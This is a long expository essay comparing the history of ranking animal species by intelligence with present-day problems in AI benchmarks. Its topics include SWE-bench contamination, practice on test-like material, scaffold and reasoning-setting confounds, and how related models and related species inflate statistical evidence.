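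Practice on similar tasks leaves no copied text, but a tester can look for it by changing the format of the questions, or by giving every model the same extra practice and seeing which ones gain most. Optimisation against a known test is harder to detect unless the developer describes it. One sign, which a transfer test is meant to reveal, is that a model improves a lot on the public test but little on a new test of the same ability.

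### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the revised code passes a set of tests the model can't see. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024, after experienced engineers had filtered out badly specified or unfairly graded problems from the original SWE-bench.

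On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for additional fixes that the description left out.

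OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, so that 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination, which could give a model details that the descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that a parameter of that name had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software. Its training data had evidently included information about that later release.

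OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

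This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much their scores or their order changed. Suppose a model would solve a share *a* of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share *f*. Its score is

$$a + f(1-a).$$

If two models have memorised the same share of the answers, the better one stays ahead by a smaller margin, but if the shares differ, the order can change. A model that would solve 70% of the problems unaided but has memorised 34 of the 500 answers could overtake an uncontaminated model that solves 72%. OpenAI's questioning did not measure *f* for any model.

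OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially developers of open models. This is a reason for outside checks, but OpenAI also published examples from its own model, and anyone can compare the quoted answers with the original fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, citing faulty tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. Ganhotra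 notes, however, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already attached warnings about memorisation to their scores on the benchmark.

### Practice without the answers

Practice on test-like material may distort comparisons between models more than contamination does, though contamination gets most of the attention. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after, because developers began to describe mixing test-like material into early training around then. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

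They then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. None came from the tests themselves. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

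Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some of the older models on the practice material and left others alone, which produced a gap much like the one between new and old models. Training both groups removed the gap. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. On MMLU, a model is normally shown four lettered answers and picks one. In the alternative format, the model isn't shown the list, and the tester checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared in this format. On two other benchmarks that normally use the alternative format, the newer models had no clear lead until the experimenters rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which produced a lead of 11 or 12 points.

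If the newer models had mainly memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept much of their lead in the other format. They seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more about the subjects. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models and the open Pythia models. Afterwards, all three families improved at similar rates with more computing power, and none was clearly ahead.

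### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. The researchers similarly propose giving every language model the same practice before the test. Moritz Hardt, who worked on this research, considers current benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

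Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark and compared the rankings that resulted. The extra training raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, this means that the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%.

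Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because the same training could push every benchmark towards measuring how well a model responds to that kind of training. As some evidence against this, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the base models, before any extra training, by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78, so the extra training seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. For models that had been trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of the pairs should have been easy to rank.

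The choice of practice material can distort a comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of reasoning problems. Its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose a method that needs only one example with its answer. The model practises first on that example, then on the test questions without their answers. It answers each test question several times, and the training rewards its most common answer.

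When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the test questions, the models did about equally well on the other half, which suggests that they hadn't just memorized answers. Wang and Heckel then used the method to compare a base model for mathematics with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions had led by 27 points on average in published results, and almost all of that lead disappeared. One version, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead, so equal preparation doesn't simply make all models look alike.

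### Is practice part of the ability?

There is a good case for counting practice as part of a model's ability, because people use a model as its developer trained it and most buyers won't train it again. If thousands of practice problems have made a model better at mathematics, it is better at mathematics, just as a person would be. Giving models the same preparation can hide a difference in ability. The 600,000 problems Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used amount to a long course in mathematics, and two students may do equally well after a course even if only one knew the material before. The 19-point lead on GSM8K may therefore have reflected a real difference in what the models could do.

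The lead on MMLU is harder to defend in this way, because changing the format nearly removed it. Few users need a model to choose among four lettered answers, so that skill is mostly incidental to the test. Practice that helps with only one format adds little to the ability the test is supposed to measure. Memorised answers add even less, since a user's own problem won't be in the test.

Whether to equalise preparation also depends on what the ranking is for. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that trains every model before testing it, presents this as a choice between a weaker student who crammed for the test and a stronger one who came unprepared. A company that plans to train a model on its own data should usually prefer the stronger student, but one that needs a model to work today may do better with the student who crammed, as long as the test closely resembles the job.

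Practice was a more serious problem for rankings of animals than it is for most AI benchmarks. The animal tests were supposed to measure how well a species learns, so an animal that already knew part of the solution could score higher without being a better learner. Most benchmarks measure what a model can already do, including what it learned in training. But when someone uses the scores to claim that one developer has found a better way to build models, the newer models' extra practice is as misleading as the adult wrasse's years on the reef.

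### Breeding for the test

The wrasse's ancestors had to deal with clients, but nobody bred wrasse, or any other species in these comparisons, to do well on tests like the plate task. AI developers, by contrast, know the popular benchmarks, profit from high scores, and control what their models learn.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open method of using benchmarks to select training data. The researchers take examples from benchmarks and score a sample of 10 million documents by how closely they resemble those examples. They then train a program to predict the scores for the rest of the collection and keep the highest-scoring documents. A model trained on these documents may never see a test question, but all its training data was selected for its resemblance to the tests. Benchmarks can also influence the choice of data less directly.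 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their mixtures of training data partly by trying alternatives and comparing benchmark scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this competition as a game. Each developer's model has some underlying quality, and the developer can raise the model's score by spending money on preparing it for the test. The game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever amounts the developers spend, at least one could do better by changing only its own. If the leaderboard gives every model the same tuning before the test, then under fairly mild conditions the game has a single equilibrium, in which the models rank by underlying quality. A developer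 then gains much less from extra preparation, because every model will get similar preparation anyway.

The result in *Leaderboard Incentives* assumes that each model has one underlying quality to rank, which is open to dispute. There is also a practical obstacle, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to train their commercial models. Wang and Heckel's method gets around the lack of data, but it still has to change the model's parameters, so a leaderboard can't use it on a closed model.

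## How the choice of species undermined the rankings

Many psychologists used these rankings to try to retrace how intelligence evolved, which even a perfectly fair test would not have justified. Macphail reports that early psychologists widely believed living animals still displayed some of the stages through which human intellect had passed. On that view, a goldfish's score could stand in for a remote human ancestor's, and a rat's score for a more recent ancestor's.

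### The ladder and the tree

The belief goes back to Aristotle, who introduced into Western thought the *Scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which orders living things from lowest to highest. Twentieth-century psychologists wrote of a phylogenetic scale instead ("phylogenetic" means related to evolutionary descent), but they still put fish near the bottom, rats higher up and monkeys near the top.

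Evolution produces a tree in which each fork marks an ancestral population that split in two, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. The lineages of goldfish and rats separated more than 400 million years ago, and both have kept evolving since. Their last common ancestor was a fish, but not a goldfish. Dewey likewise points out in an online psychology textbook that cats did not descend from rats, or monkeys from cats.

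An evolutionary tree can look like a ladder on paper because its tips have to appear in some order. Bitterman's animals often appear as goldfish, turtle, pigeon, rat, monkey. Swapping the two branches at any fork doesn't change how the species are related, so rat, monkey, pigeon, turtle, goldfish is just as correct. A tree of five species has four forks, which allows 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 correct orders, including some with the monkey second.

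### Beach and the white rat

Frank Beach complained in 1950 that comparative psychologists had almost stopped comparing species. *The Snark was a Boojum* (Macrì and Richter, 2015) summarises his survey of a leading journal of comparative psychology from 1911 to 1948. The number of articles rose over that period, while the number of species studied roughly halved. By the late 1940s, about 70% of the articles were about the Norway rat, usually the white laboratory strain. About 80% of the studies were about learning, reflexes or the senses, and very few were about social, emotional or reproductive behaviour.

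Beach accepted that concentrating on one species had some advantages, but argued that nobody could build a sensible comparative psychology from rats and humans alone. Macphail went further and pointed out that most of the rat studies did not compare rats with any other species.

Thorndike had suggested that every animal learns by the same process, which gave researchers a reason to study whichever species was cheap and easy to keep. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in 1938 that, apart from enormous differences of complexity, he expected rats and humans to differ only in verbal behaviour. Mackenzie (1989), in *On Why There Are So Few Comparisons in Comparative Psychology*, also argues that the belief in general laws of learning discouraged close study of how species differ. The belief was hard to correct because it led researchers to skip the experiments that might have refuted it.

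Beach's count shows that psychologists had very little evidence for general claims about animals, but not that any particular ranking was wrong. They could fix the lack of evidence by testing more species.

### Hodos and Campbell's objection

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to the phylogenetic scale and to the kind of species Bitterman had compared. Testing more species would not by itself resolve their objections, because a researcher who wants to show how intelligence evolved needs evidence of how it changed along a line of descent. They wrote that animals such as goldfish, turtles, pigeons and rats "are not representative of a common evolutionary lineage", so the differences between them do not support general conclusions about how intelligence evolved.

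Bitterman reported that turtles improved over reversals of place but not of colour. Even if that result is right, a table of living species cannot show whether the common ancestor of turtles and mammals lacked the ability to improve with colours and mammals later gained it, or the ancestor had the ability and turtles lost it.

A single species also represents a large group poorly. In Fink's maze, eastern painted turtles ranked above rats and cats, while the other turtles and tortoises came last. Whether reptiles ranked above or below those mammals therefore depended on which species the experimenter tested.

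Macphail accepted the criticism that comparing one species from each of four vertebrate classes could not show how a behaviour evolved.

### What distant species can show

Bitterman conceded much less. He replied in 1975 that biologists infer the anatomy of extinct animals from their living descendants, and that psychologists can do the same with behaviour. If several species share a trait, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from their common ancestor. Comparing more distantly related species lets researchers infer the traits of an older ancestor, and makes them more likely to find a difference if learning has changed at all.

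This method suits random matching, which Bitterman found in goldfish, turtles and pigeons but never in mammals. The common ancestor of all these animals probably matched too, because that history requires only one change, the loss of matching in the line leading to mammals.

Another of Bitterman's results fits the evolutionary tree less well. When food stops coming, rats that have been earning large rewards give up sooner than rats that have been earning small ones. Goldfish and painted turtles give up later after large rewards, and pigeons seem to resemble rats. Bitterman thought that none of his patterns, including this one, required a trait to have disappeared or evolved twice. But biologists now place turtles closer to birds than to mammals. On that tree, a trait found in rats and pigeons but not in turtles requires at least two changes. Either an early ancestor gained it and turtles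 lost it, or mammals and birds gained it separately. The conclusion about the ancestor depends on having the right tree, and with only one species tested per branch, there is little else to check it against.

Bitterman knew that lineages could mislead him by losing traits or evolving them independently, though he doubted that separate lineages would often evolve nearly identical behaviour when many genes affect it. His method is sound in principle, but it needs many more species than he had. Hodos and Campbell were too strict if they meant that distantly related species can reveal nothing about evolution.

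He also suggested ordering animals by how recently each shared an ancestor with humans. This order is legitimate, but it ranks species by kinship with people rather than intelligence. It also ranks turtles and pigeons equally, because both share the same last common ancestor with us.

Macphail defended the use of distantly related species because they suit the question of whether animals differ in intelligence at all. He added that a difference could also teach us about the mechanisms of learning, whatever the animals' ancestry. If goldfish form simple associations normally but truly never improve over reversals, then rats must use something beyond simple association when they improve. Similarly, if a theory attributes two behaviours to one mechanism, a species that shows only one of them counts against the theory. Rats react to a cut in their reward and also give up sooner after large rewards,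 while goldfish and turtles do neither, as expected if the two effects have the same cause.

These arguments all assume that the difference is real, but the goldfish improved once the procedure changed. Choosing a fish and a monkey to maximise the chance of finding a difference in intellect also maximises the chance that any difference in performance comes from the apparatus, the food or the animals' senses.

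### Grades without a ladder

Some psychologists tried to keep the idea of higher and lower intelligence without the single scale. They used the term *anagenesis*, which Gilbert Gottlieb defined in 1984 as progressive evolution of adaptive behaviour, learning ability or intelligence. In this view, separate lineages can each climb through similar levels, called grades. A bird and a monkey might reach the same grade independently, and a fish might be at a lower grade without being an ancestor of either. In *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, Greenberg defends the idea against Campbell and Hodos, discusses complexity as a sign of evolutionary progress, and recommends a modified form of the *Scala naturae*.

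Macphail explains that we could learn about evolution from grades only if intelligence grew by adding new mechanisms in the same sequence in every lineage, with each mechanism depending on all the earlier ones. If every lineage acquires mechanisms 1, 2 and 3 in that order, a fish with 1 and 2 illustrates a stage that the ancestors of an animal with all three passed through. But if one lineage has 1 and 2 while another has 1 and 3, neither is at a higher grade.

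The idea can be tested because it predicts that species' abilities are nested, with each species having all the abilities of those ranked below it. I know of no evidence that this is generally true. Great apes, parrots and crows pass several of the same difficult tests, which suggests that distant lineages can arrive at similar abilities, but doesn't show that they acquired them in the same order. Even without evidence of a shared order, a psychologist may call one species more intelligent because it solves a wider range of problems. But that comparison describes living animals, and doesn't show that the less successful species resembles an ancestor of the other.

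The dispute is easier to settle once the questions are separated, because each needs a different comparison group.

| Question | Suitable comparison group | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do any animals differ in how they learn? | Distant relatives with very different ways of life | The test suits one of them better |
| What could a common ancestor do? | Several species from each branch that descends from it | A lineage lost the trait, or two evolved it separately |
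| How did an ability change within one group? | Close relatives that differ in the ability | The answer may not apply outside the group |
| Does an ability go with brain size, diet or social life? | Many species from many lineages | The researcher counts relatives as separate evidence |

### Relatives are not separate data points

The last row of the table raises a statistical problem, because closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos both have large brains and do well on many tests, but they inherited most of their features from a common ancestor that lived perhaps one or two million years ago. Together they provide only a little more evidence about how brain size relates to intelligence than either would alone. Language models built from the same base weights raise a similar problem.

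Felsenstein pointed out in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) that most ordinary tests of correlation assume independent data points. Species on a branching tree are not independent, so these tests make a result look more significant than it is. According to the tutorial *Phylogenetically independent contrasts* (2015), biologists had already noticed the problem but had underrated it.

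Felsenstein's remedy is to analyse the differences that arose at each fork of the tree. Each difference, called an independent contrast, summarises how much a trait changed across that fork (LibreTexts, *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts*).

In a made-up example, species A and B split two million years ago, and so did C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs split nine million years ago.

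| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 12 | 36 |
| C | 30 | 84 |
| D | 32 | 80 |

Within each pair, the species with the bigger brain scores slightly lower. But if we treat the four species as independent points, brain volume and score have a correlation of 0.98, with a *p*-value of about 0.02, which makes it look as if bigger brains produce better scores.

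To calculate the contrasts, subtract one value from the other at each fork and divide by the square root of the time that separates the two:

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the two values of a trait, and *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the two branches since the fork. Species that split longer ago have had more time to diverge by chance. If traits change at random, the typical difference grows with the square root of time, so the division puts old and recent forks on the same scale.

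A and B each have a branch of two million years, so we divide the differences between them by √(2 + 2) = 2. Their brains differ by 2 and their scores by −4, which gives contrasts of 1 and −2. C and D give the same contrasts.

For the oldest fork, we use the average of each pair as an estimate of its ancestor. That gives a brain of 11 and a score of 38 for one ancestor, and 31 and 82 for the other. Each ancestor's branch is 7 million years long. Because the averages are only estimates, the method lengthens each branch by *v*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>/(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>) for the pair below it, which is (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1. Each branch is now 8, so the divisor is √(8 + 8) = 4.

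| Fork | Brain contrast | Score contrast |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | −2 |
| C and D | 1 | −2 |
| The two pairs | 5 | 11 |

The correlation between the contrasts is 0.86, with a *p*-value of about 0.14. The calculation forces the line through zero because the order in which we subtract the species is arbitrary. At two of the three forks, the side with the bigger brain scored lower, even though the four original points seemed to agree. All the support for bigger brains comes from the remaining fork, nine million years ago, and anything else that changed on either side of it, such as eyesight or diet, would explain the scores just as well.

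The method needs a tree with reasonable branch lengths and some assumption about how traits change. It matters most when relatives resemble one another in what the researcher is measuring. It also doesn't correct errors in the scores, so if C and D scored well because they could see the apparatus better, the contrasts would contain the same error.

### Thirty-six species

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and many colleagues tried to do this properly for a mental ability. They tested 567 animals from 36 species on the same two tasks, then asked which features of a species best predicted its score, using generalised least squares to account for relatedness. Garland and Ives (2000) had shown in *Using the Past to Predict the Present* that this method and Felsenstein's contrasts are functionally identical.

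In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the visible food, because its hand or beak would hit the wall. Each animal had ten trials. The other task, A-not-B, is the hidden-food test described earlier, in which the animal has to resist going back to the old hiding place.

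The great apes did best. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of success across all the species. Brain size relative to body size did not significantly predict scores overall. It did among primates, but less strongly than absolute size. MacLean and colleagues also linked self-control to the variety of foods a species eats, but found that social group size was not a strong predictor.

This was a big improvement on Warren's graph or Fink's maze. Many laboratories had followed the same procedure, and the researchers tested competing explanations instead of ranking the species. But 23 of the 36 species were primates, six were other mammals and seven were birds. MacLean and colleagues warned that the results might not apply beyond primates. Correcting for relatedness stops a researcher from counting 23 primates as 23 independent cases, but it can't make up for the lack of data on other lineages.

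### Ravens, crows and jackdaws

A study of birds soon provided a test of that warning. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. Some of their results are shown below, beside scores from the earlier study.

| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
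|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, but neither species made a mistake on this task. So an animal doesn't need a large brain to do well on it.

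The scores at the top of the table are too close to perfect to give a reliable ranking. The ten jackdaws made three errors in 100 trials, and the bonobos' error rate was about five in 100. The task may be too easy to separate these species.

Brain size still predicted scores among birds. When Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three species with the original seven, birds with larger brains did better. So the relationship may hold among primates and among birds separately, with birds needing much smaller brains to reach a given score. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons could explain this better than brain volume, although they had no neuron counts for birds. I would be cautious about the bird result too, because five of the ten species belong to the crow family and much of the pattern could come from that one lineage.

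Other animals don't fit brain size well either. Guppies have done about as well as most of the birds and mammals in the 2014 study, and parrots have done poorly despite having large brains for their bodies, according to van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*

### Experience with transparent objects

The cylinder task tests self-control only if the animal knows what a transparent wall is. An animal that has never encountered one may bump into the tube because it doesn't know anything is there, not because it lacks self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that children need experience with transparent objects to do well on the task. They also obtained trial-by-trial results for the seven bird species in the 2014 study and found that four, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved over the ten trials. Those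 birds may have been learning about the tube during the trials used to score their self-control.

Van Horik and colleagues tested this with pheasants, which they hatched in incubators and raised under the same conditions. The 81 birds in the analysis did two tasks, one with a transparent cylinder and one with a transparent barrier, and the order varied between birds. On either task, birds that had already done the other one pecked at the transparent wall less and got the mealworm sooner, apparently because they had learned something general about see-through obstacles.

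The experienced birds were also quicker to take a mealworm lying in the open, so part of their improvement in speed may have come from being more at ease in the test area. Greater ease is a less convincing explanation for why they pecked the wall less.

The pheasant results gave a further reason to doubt the task. If both versions measure self-control, a bird that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. The rank correlation between pecks at the two walls was only 0.12, which is not statistically significant. The time a bird took to reach the food was slightly more consistent between versions. A single trial per task is a noisy measure, so it could have obscured consistent differences in self-control, but the results show little sign of them. Birds that kept pecking at unreachable mealworms under a clear dish also pecked more at the transparent walls, so the task was partly measuring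 persistence.

The evidence is mixed. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* (Lucon-Xiccato, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers raised guppies in glass tanks, in tanks with opaque walls, or among transparent obstacles. Their upbringing made no difference to their scores on the cylinder task. Experience may matter for some species and not others. If so, it would be difficult to compare species by applying the same correction to all of them.

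The same objection applies to the ravens and crows. All of Kabadayi's birds had experience with transparent surfaces from a young age, which may have helped them match the apes. Captive apes have often had similar experience, because the people who test them tend to sit behind clear barriers. So the perfect scores don't show that ravens and chimpanzees have equal self-control. They still refute the idea that success across birds and mammals simply follows brain size, because a brain of 14.5 cm³ was enough for the task.

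### What more species could not fix

Better sampling corrected one of the old faults. Readers could see which lineages the 2014 study lacked, and tests on only 25 birds showed that its main result did not carry over from apes to crows. Rankings like Fink's made no general claim that researchers could test so clearly by adding a species.

Testing more species could not settle what the tasks measured. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) praised the size of the database but objected that it gave no insight into the evolution of self-control. Researchers usually use that term for giving up a small reward now to get a bigger one later, and neither task offers that choice. Kabadayi and colleagues agree and say the cylinder task measures motor self-regulation, which means holding back a movement.

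They criticized the A-not-B test more harshly. Each animal had only one trial, nine of the species did not take the test, and one of the three containers never held food. As they understand the scoring, an animal that searched this unused middle container counted as lacking self-control, even though it had no habit of going there that it needed to resist.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, argue that researchers have been lumping different abilities together. They analysed five tasks that another team had given to primates and found that the tasks fell into two groups. One group included A-not-B and waiting for a larger reward, and the other included tasks that involved reaching around a clear screen or avoiding a swinging door. If they are right, a combined score for the cylinder task and A-not-B averages two different abilities.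 However, their data came from only seven species, four of them great apes, so their sample has the same weakness as the one it is meant to correct.

Dunbar and Shultz also reanalysed the data on the 36 species and found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on A-not-B. They connect this with a region at the front of the brain that, on one theory, only monkeys and apes have. They did not correct for relatedness because earlier analyses had found that doing so made no difference. But monkeys and apes are a single branch of the evolutionary tree, and they share good eyesight, grasping hands and, in captivity, long experience of people hiding food under cups, as well as that brain region. Testing another twenty monkey species would therefore add hardly any evidence about which of these features matters. To find out, researchers need animals from other branches that have some of the features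 without the rest.

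## What counts as one model, and which models are compared

Like the sample of 36 species, AI leaderboards contain many close relatives. It is also often unclear what each entry is. Chimpanzees in different laboratories belong to the same species, but one model's name may cover several versions of its weights (its parameters), several reasoning settings and many scaffolds.

### The configuration behind the name

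*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines what is ranked as a full configuration, which includes the model, scaffold, stopping rule and budget. To credit a score to the model alone, a tester needs results for several models in each scaffold and several scaffolds for each model.

Public records rarely come close to that. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI has stopped using. Only 46% of the entries named a single model in a usable way, and some used different names for the same model. After cleaning up the names by hand, Liu and colleagues counted 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings.

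In these records, a scaffold doesn't add the same number of points to every model, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Of the scaffolds Agentless and EPAM AI/Run, one scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. Different teams built and tuned the entries, so other differences between them may explain this. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a more controlled test of three models in four scaffolds, with nothing else changed. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another, but each pairing was tested on only 15 tasks, so these results could owe a lot to chance.

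The reasoning setting can matter as much. On a set of engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), GPT-5.4 scored 0.951 at its default setting, which produces no written reasoning, and 0.997 at medium effort. The benchmark's five best models scored between 0.967 and 0.990 on the same problems, so GPT-5.4 would rank below all five at its default setting and above all five at medium effort. Its lead over at least one of them at medium effort is within that model's margin of error.

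Sometimes even the weights differ from what readers expect. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. In April 2025 its operators said that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They also promised to add the version Meta had released to the public (quoted in Willison, 2025).

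This matters most to people who use a leaderboard to track progress in models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that when a new entry beats the previous one, the gain may come from a better model, a better scaffold or a better match between the two.

### Models that resemble one another

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. They used mistakes because two good models will agree on many correct answers even if they are unrelated.

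The first dataset had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the second dataset, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. In that dataset, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture.

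But family ties explain only part of the 60% agreement, so the figure doesn't measure ancestry. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Some wrong answers are probably more plausible than others, which a comparison with random picking ignores. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since models that gave the correct answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice.

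Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement that high is hard to explain without some connection between the models, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public link. For comparison, a Llama model that can read images and a closely related text-only one agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) tried to reconstruct models' family trees with a method from genetics. They gave each model the beginnings of 128 short texts, 32 times each, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. In their analogy, a model is a population, a text is a gene, and the continuations are variants of that gene. The similarity between two models is 1 if each continuation is as frequent in one model as in the other, and 0 if they never continue a text the same way.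 A standard algorithm then turns the similarities into a tree.

The method worked well on five models from the Mistral family, whose creators had published the models' ancestry. It recovered the whole tree when tested with mathematical texts, but with computer code it got the branching right and put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly sorted models into their known families, and the distances helped predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting.

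Similar output doesn't prove descent, however. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up near each other, although none descends from another. Their developers had trained all three on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. A tree also gives each model only one line of ancestors, but developers can merge two models or train a model on the answers of an unrelated one.

### How much evidence forty models provide

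Relatedness does most harm when a researcher compares many models to find out what makes them good. Suppose there are *n* models in families of *m*, and that members of a family have a correlation of *ρ* in whatever the analysis leaves unexplained. They provide about as much evidence as this number of unrelated models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 40 models in families of four, with an assumed correlation of 0.8, that is

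$$\frac{40}{1 + 3 \times 0.8} = \frac{40}{3.4} \approx 12.$$

The 40 models come from ten families, so they would count as ten if the models within each family were identical and as 40 if those models had nothing in common.

Now suppose the researcher claims that some kind of training data goes with high scores, and the four models in each family share their data. With 40 unrelated models, a correlation of about 0.31 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with 12 it would have to reach about 0.58. A researcher who treats the 40 as unrelated will therefore report many patterns that are due only to chance. Felsenstein's contrasts correct this mistake in comparisons of species.

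The formula applies in full only to features that a whole family shares. Comparing related models can be an advantage when studying size, which varies within a family. If each family contains a small, a medium and a large model trained on the same data, the differences within families are good evidence about the effect of size, because the data stay the same.

Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied a varied population of models and reported that abilities differ in how they relate to model size and instruction tuning. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate model families the population contained, as well as how many models.

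Linguists face the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model with one component that all languages in a family share and another that is specific to each language. AI researchers could use the same method if they knew which models belong to the same family.

### Comparing just two models

None of this weakens a plain comparison of two models, and relatedness can even make one more precise. A model that solves 80% of 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, because another 500 questions might have suited it better or worse. If two models find the same questions hard, an unlucky set of questions lowers both scores. With a standard error of *σ* for each model and a correlation of *r* between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

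$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

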